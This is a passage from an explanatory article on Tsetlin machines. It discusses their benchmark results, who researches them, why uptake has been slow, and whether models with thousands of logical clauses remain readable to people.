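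The older scores come from a 2017 paper, and Granmo and colleagues used a modified version of the dataset, so the comparison is weak. They also write that the graph's nodes represent the pictures before and after each action. If GraphTM received the intermediate arrangements, its task was easier. A comparison with a current language model on the same questions would be more informative.

Tsetlin machines have also been used to make word embeddings. Neural language models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for related words. Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues proposed representing words as logical expressions instead, in a paper in the 2024 Findings of EACL, a European conference on language processing. *Omni TM-AE* (2025) extends this by using the full range of the automata's counters, which holds more information than the final decision to include or exclude a literal.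 These embeddings can be input for other programs, but they do not write text.

Hnilov has built a TM that generates text in imitation of Shakespeare, one character at a time. He announced it in July on the forum Hacker News under his username (BooBSD, 2026). The model turns the preceding characters into a bit string of fixed length, and an FPTM uses that string to predict the next character. Training takes between a few minutes and a few hours on a desktop computer. He calls the model a proof of concept, and his announcement includes no measure of the text's quality.

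Imitating Shakespeare one character at a time is a common beginner's exercise with neural networks. Current language models can answer questions and write working software, but no Tsetlin machine appears able to do either. Granmo does not seem to have said publicly whether he intends to build one that can.

### Who works on Tsetlin machines?

The field has had its own symposium, ISTM, since 2022. According to ISTM's *Call for papers* (2026), the organisers moved the deadline three times, from 1 July to 19 July. Many conferences extend deadlines, so this is weak evidence about the number of submissions. Literal Labs sponsors the best student paper award and Anzyz sponsors the best paper award. Granmo has a role in both companies.

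TM research also appears at larger conferences. ML Anthology's index page for Granmo lists nine of his papers, including some at AAAI in 2023 and 2025 and at IJCAI in 2022 and 2023. The literature includes at least 55 TM papers, from which the torchtsetlin documentation catalogues 3,295 results. Citations by unconnected researchers would measure influence better, but no good count seems to be available.

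Much of the work comes from a small group of researchers. The GraphTM paper's 15 authors are all at the University of Agder, and other recent papers add co-authors at Newcastle and Pittsburgh. Gao and colleagues look more independent, with four of the seven authors at Stanford, but their co-author Yadav had already written several TM papers with Granmo. An ICLR 2025 paper by Qi, Chauhan and colleagues is a clearer case of outside interest. It uses TMs to combine what separate devices have learned without pooling their data, and *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) cites it.

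Hnilov is another example, though few people on Hacker News seem to have noticed his September 2025 announcement of the FPTM, which had three points and one comment, his own, ten months later. Most posts there get little attention, so this does not mean experts examined the method and rejected it.

Funders have shown more interest. The Research Council of Norway's *Logic-based Artificial Intelligence Everywhere* records a grant of 14.6 million kroner for TM hardware, and CAIR announced that the bank Sparebanken Sør and the university were investing 35 million, presumably kroner. Researchers at Newcastle have built a TM chip. TechRadar's *'Up to 1,000x faster': AI startup wants to make GPU training obsolete* reports Literal Labs' own best-case claim that its technology is up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional GPU training. Customers using TMs in their products would be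 better evidence of uptake than grants or advertised savings.

### Why has uptake been slow?

One explanation is neural networks' head start. Granmo told sciencenorway.no, in the interview published on 4 February 2024, that thousands of researchers have spent 20–30 years improving them. This surely makes comparisons uneven, but the same argument would apply to any new method, including ones that never catch up. TM researchers can also reuse work done on neural networks. Shende and colleagues borrowed loss functions designed for neural networks, and torchtsetlin runs on PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building them. With help like this, catching up should take much less than 20 years if the method has the potential.

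Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022) give a different explanation in *On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron*. They say the TM has not become "the go-to method" mainly because its concepts and theory differ from those of neural networks. To make it more familiar, they compare it with the perceptron, an early and simple neural network. In a weighted TM, each clause has a weight that rises by one when the clause correctly matches an example and falls by one when it matches wrongly. They show that a perceptron adjusts its weights in a similar way.

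The analogy does not cover how clauses acquire their literals. Sharma and colleagues cited proofs for two-input cases such as XOR, but could only conjecture that clauses find the right patterns in general. The theory was therefore incomplete as well as unfamiliar, which may put off some researchers, although engineers use many methods, including neural networks, without a full theory of why they work.

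A third reason may be that potential users don't need to switch. Robert Jenssen thinks researchers can improve neural networks instead. His research centre, for example, built knowledge of what a breast looks like into a neural network that detects possible cancer in mammograms. A hospital that already uses neural networks could adopt such an improvement without replacing its tools. This argument doesn't identify a flaw in Granmo's method.

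Software has been another obstacle. Thambawita and colleagues write that it "has not kept pace" with the range of uses for TMs. In most earlier libraries, researchers had to write low-level code to try a new learning rule and move their data out of the usual neural network tools before training. The team knew of only one earlier timing comparison between libraries, which covered only MNIST and didn't report accuracy or settings.

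Small scale is probably both a cause and an effect of low uptake. People who need to recognise colour photographs or generate fluent text have no strong TM result to persuade them to try the method. With few users, fewer people write software and run large experiments, which could explain why nobody seems to have tried ImageNet.

A shortage of researchers or computing power does not explain the CIFAR-10 results well. The dataset is small, several groups have worked on it, and Granmo's group ran most of its GraphTM experiments on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Memory is not the problem either, since even the IMDb model takes only 200 MB. More users might find better ways to encode images or train clauses, but adding clauses to the existing designs has brought smaller and smaller gains.

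## Can people still read the rules when there are thousands of them?

People can read almost any single clause in a large Tsetlin machine (TM) and can trace a single prediction with a computer's help, but nobody can take in the whole model at once. The four XOR clauses that Granmo printed in 2018 to show how readable his method is contain eight literals in total. His 2018 machine for handwritten digits had 40,000 clauses. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Helin and colleagues used 2,000 clauses for each of ten classes and allowed up to 64 literals per clause, so a full printout could run to 20,000 clauses and 1.28 million literals.

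Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model decomposable if each of its parts makes sense by itself, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. He argues that consisting of rules does not by itself make a system readable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later work follows him in treating size as decisive. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) argues that combining many trees destroys their transparency. A TM's vote similarly combines many clauses, although a clause is simpler than a tree.

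TMs do best on decomposability, but how well they do depends on the input. A clause about words or blood pressure is easy to grasp. A clause in Helin and colleagues' machine covers a patch of nine pixels, with 24 possible brightness tests for each pixel. A reader can state exactly what such a clause requires, but 64 thresholds on nine pixels probably don't match any part of a ship that has a name.

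Following one prediction is harder because no clause determines the answer alone. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes a milder version of this problem in ordered rule lists, where the rule that fires explains the answer only if the reader also knows why earlier rules did not fire. In a TM, any number of other clauses may outvote the one the reader is looking at.

Helin and colleagues report the votes for one photograph of a ship. In all ten classes, including "ship", some clauses voting against the class matched the photograph. Ship had the most matching clauses in favour, followed by automobile and frog, and the class sums for both ship and automobile exceeded the voting margin T of 20,000. Clauses in this machine are weighted, and each class has only 2,000 of them, so the matching clauses in favour of ship and automobile must have had an average weight above 10.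 The tally is useful for showing that the machine barely separated ship from automobile, but someone would have to go through the matching clauses to learn what in the picture produced the votes.

### Shorter clauses

Granmo and ten co-authors concede in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* that large collections of clauses tend to produce long clauses, which are harder to read. Their remedy is to give each clause a literal budget. When a clause exceeds it, Type I feedback treats the clause as if it did not match, so every literal moves towards exclusion until the clause is short enough. Type II feedback is unchanged and can still push a clause over budget for a while.

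The team tried seven budgets from 1 to 64 literals. This table compares the most accurate budget with no limit:

| Task | No limit: accuracy, average literals | Best budget | With budget: accuracy, average literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC Sports articles | 94.1%, 44.1 | 8 | 99.1%, 1.9 |
| TREC questions | 85.8%, 96.2 | 32 | 93.2%, 1.1 |
| IMDb reviews | 84.2%, 27.0 | 64 | 87.7%, 4.1 |
| MNIST | 98.3%, 47.7 | 16 | 98.4%, 10.8 |
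| MNIST, convolutional | 99.3%, 40.3 | 16 | 99.3%, 13.4 |
| CIFAR photographs, vehicle or animal | 94.2%, 60.4 | 64 | 94.2%, 34.1 |
| Winner of a Hex board game | 81.4%, 13.8 | 64 | 82.2%, 10.2 |

Picking the best of seven budgets makes the method look slightly better than it is, so the smallest gains may be luck. The results are still a good reply to the complaint about long clauses, especially for text, where the budget made clauses much shorter and more accurate.

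In the text results, though, clauses average 1.1 literals, so most probably test a single word. Such a machine adds up votes for individual words, much as a simple linear model does, and makes little use of its ability to combine features. The same paper proves that a TM limited to one literal per clause cannot reliably learn XOR, the task Granmo chose to demonstrate this ability.

Images need longer clauses. On the vehicle-or-animal task, a budget of 8 literals lowered accuracy to 91.2%. Very tight budgets can backfire. With a budget of one literal, the convolutional machine scored 40.9% on MNIST and its clauses averaged 18.6 literals. The team attributes this to such short clauses matching too many wrong examples, so that Type II feedback keeps adding literals in search of better ones.

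A literal budget also leaves the number of clauses unchanged, and using fewer clauses may help readers more. With no limit on length, a machine with 250 clauses reached 97.0% on MNIST and averaged 4.0 literals per clause, while one with 8,000 clauses reached 98.3% and averaged 47.7. The larger machine is 1.3 points more accurate but has about 380 times as many literals, so the smaller one would be the better choice for many purposes.

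### Summaries of the clauses

Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, acknowledge that reading clauses one by one does not necessarily scale to thousands of them. They propose scoring each feature by how often it appears in the clauses that vote for a class, with a separate score for its negation. To explain a single prediction, they count only the clauses that match. They also calculate which range of values the clauses favour for measurements such as age or price. These results come directly from the clauses, so users can watch the scores change during training.

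The scores don't show which literals occur together, and that can be the whole pattern. In the XOR machine, the clauses for the answer 1 are "x0 AND NOT x1" and "x1 AND NOT x0", so each of the four literals appears once. A machine that learned the opposite function would have the clauses "x0 AND x1" and "NOT x0 AND NOT x1". Each literal again appears once, so the two machines get identical scores even though they disagree on every input.

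Blakely and Granmo compared their scores with SHAP, a common method for dividing the credit for a prediction among the input features, and found that the two largely agreed. This supports the scores, but it also weakens the case for choosing a TM to get them, because SHAP works on neural networks too. A TM offers clauses, which a neural network doesn't, but the summary replaces them.

### Fewer clauses, but longer or deeper ones

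Another approach is to let each clause vote on more inputs by counting partial matches. In Hnilov's Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine (FPTM), a clause's vote starts at its number of literals or a set limit, whichever is smaller, and drops by one for each failed literal, to a minimum of zero. A clause with 100 literals and a limit of 50 casts 35 votes if 15 literals fail.

Hnilov tested three sizes on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes. The right-hand column multiplies out his settings:

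| Clauses per class | Accuracy | Literal limit per clause | Literals in the whole model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.18% | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 20 | 93.19% | 200 | 40,000 |
| 8,000 | 94.68% | 30 | 2.4 million |

The smallest model has only 20 clauses, but each can be 1,200 literals long. A clause also no longer works as a strict AND. Hnilov set the limit on votes equal to the limit on literals in all three models, and a clause within both limits casts one vote for each literal that holds, by his formula. It works like a long checklist on which no single item is necessary. Doctors use short checklists of this kind to score a patient's risk, but 1,200 items are too many for a person to keep track of.

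FPTM does much better on text. Hnilov's smallest model for IMDb film reviews classifies 90.15% of reviews correctly with two clauses, each with a limit of 64 literals. Each literal records whether a word or short phrase is present or absent. If the clauses keep to that limit, anyone could read the entire model in a few minutes. The model is probably the best evidence that a useful TM can be simulatable in Lipton's sense, although Hnilov did not test its readability.

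Adding layers makes clauses harder to read in a different way. Tarasyuk, Gorbenko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Tsetlin Machine*, feed the clause outputs of one TM into a second TM, which raised accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters from 82.4 to 84.7%. A second-layer clause for the digit 0 mostly lists what the digit is not, by negating all the first-layer clauses that vote for 1 to 9. With 50 such clauses per class, as in their accuracy tests, that makes 450 conditions, each itself a pattern of pixels. They still call the result highly interpretable, and they display its clauses as pictures.

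The Graph Tsetlin machine (GraphTM) also has layers, and Granmo and colleagues use a toy task to show how to read it. The machine must recognise five-letter sequences that contain three As in a row. It has four clauses and scored 100% on the test data. One of them, C2, is:

A ∧ r1:2 ∧ r1:3 ∧ ¬r1:0 ∧ ¬l1:0

The "A" is the current letter, and the other terms are messages from its neighbours. For instance, r1:2 means the letter to the left matches the first-layer part of clause 2, and l1:0 means the letter to the right matches the first-layer part of clause 0. The reader has to look these parts up. Clauses 2 and 3 begin with "A" and clause 0 with "NOT A". C2 therefore requires the current letter and the one on its left to be A, and any letter on its right must also be A. In the middle of a sequence, this means three As in a row.

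The paper's other formulas contain mistakes. Clause C1 requires the letter on the right to be both A and not A, so it can never match. When Granmo and colleagues write out C2 in full, they drop a negation, and the clause then requires the letter on the right *not* to be A. As a result, it matches at the last A in their worked example, BAAAE, instead of the middle one.

Even with the negation restored, the four clauses give wrong answers. The last letter of a sequence has no right-hand neighbour, so C2 matches BCDAA, which has only two As. C0 also matches and votes the other way, but its weight is too small to change the result. The reported accuracy of 100% suggests that the trained machine handles such sequences correctly, so the team probably introduced the errors when writing the clauses down.

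In this example, specialists made mistakes in presenting a model with four clauses, which is a bad sign for the readability of models with thousands. But the clauses are precise enough for a reader to find those mistakes with pencil and paper.

### Are the learned rules the true ones?

A readable rule is most useful if it reflects a real pattern in the data. Granmo only sketched the last step of his 2018 argument that Tsetlin machines learn "without local optima", and his group has since proved parts of the argument. Earlier proofs covered machines with one input, then XOR with two inputs. *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions* (Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, 2026) adds AND and OR, then extends the results to any number of inputs. If all labels are correct and T suits the task, the machine almost surely ends up with clauses that give the right answers.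 The proofs assume unlimited training time and set no bound on how long this takes.

The guarantee fails when examples are mislabelled, because conflicting labels for the same input keep moving the counters back and forth and the machine never settles permanently on the correct rules. Zhang and colleagues found that it still learns well in experiments, but there is no proof that it comes close to the right answer. Granmo's 2018 argument was supposed to cover wrong labels, and 40% of the labels in his XOR data were wrong, but his claim remains unproved for data like that.

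A Tsetlin machine may have misleading rules even when all its answers are right. For OR, one machine could learn the clauses "x0" and "x1", while another learns "x0" and "NOT x0 AND x1". Both are always right, but the second machine's rules seem to suggest that x1 matters only when x0 is false.

Irrelevant features can also get into the clauses. Zhang and colleagues found that when a machine has more clauses than it needs, some may include an irrelevant literal while others include its negation, so that the effects cancel out. A reader of "x0 AND NOT x1 AND x7" would reasonably conclude that x7 matters, unless they also find the clause with NOT x7. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Tsetlin machines harder to interpret, and they recommend limiting the length or number of clauses where transparency is essential.

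### Tests with readers

The paper on the literal budget includes a small check by people. The team trained a TM to sort handwritten zeros and ones without labels, and a person then judged whether each clause, displayed as a picture, was recognisable:

| Literal budget | Recognisable clauses for a group | Recognisable clauses against it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 84.9% | 32.2% |
| 800 | 85.5% | 33.0% |
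| 1,200 | 88.8% | 39.1% |
| No limit (1,568 literals) | 86.5% | 33.6% |

Budgets of 400 and 800 did no better than no limit. The budget of 1,200 did slightly better, but results varied by several points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. People could recognise only about a third of the clauses that vote against a class, even though zeros and ones are the easiest digits to tell apart. Such clauses make up half of those in a standard Tsetlin machine.

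Recognising a clause is also a weak test of understanding. It resembles the experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), where participants chose the more plausible of two rules. A person may find a rule plausible and still be unable to predict what the model will do. It would be more informative to test whether people can use a TM's clauses to predict its answers or catch its errors, but it is unclear whether anyone has done this.

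Researchers have run such experiments with other rule sets. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people used sets of rules to complete tasks, and nearly every kind of added complexity slowed them down. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a similar design that also measures accuracy and satisfaction. These studies did not involve TMs, but they suggest that a large number of clauses is an obstacle for readers. GraphTM's messages may be another, since each is effectively a new concept that the reader has to look up.

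### Compared with explaining a neural network

Helin and colleagues call the TM "completely transparent" and conclude that people can interpret it. They are right that nothing is hidden, because the clauses are the calculation itself. A list of the matching clauses and their weights therefore explains exactly why the machine gave its answer. Explanations of neural networks are usually approximations and can be wrong.

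Exact rules remain useful even when a model has too many to read. A bank could have a computer list every clause that mentions an applicant's age, even among 20,000, and delete those clauses or test how decisions change without them. Other features might still reveal age indirectly, but after deleting the clauses the bank would be certain that none of the rest use age directly.

Neural networks are not complete black boxes either. Lipton points out that an explanation made after the fact can be useful even if it does not reveal how the network works. But it may also mislead, and Blakely and Granmo cite research showing that people can easily manipulate such approximations.

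On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 270,000 parameters is much more accurate than Helin and colleagues' Tsetlin machine, which has 1.28 million possible literals. A single literal means much more to a reader than a single parameter does, but both models are too large for anyone to work through by hand.
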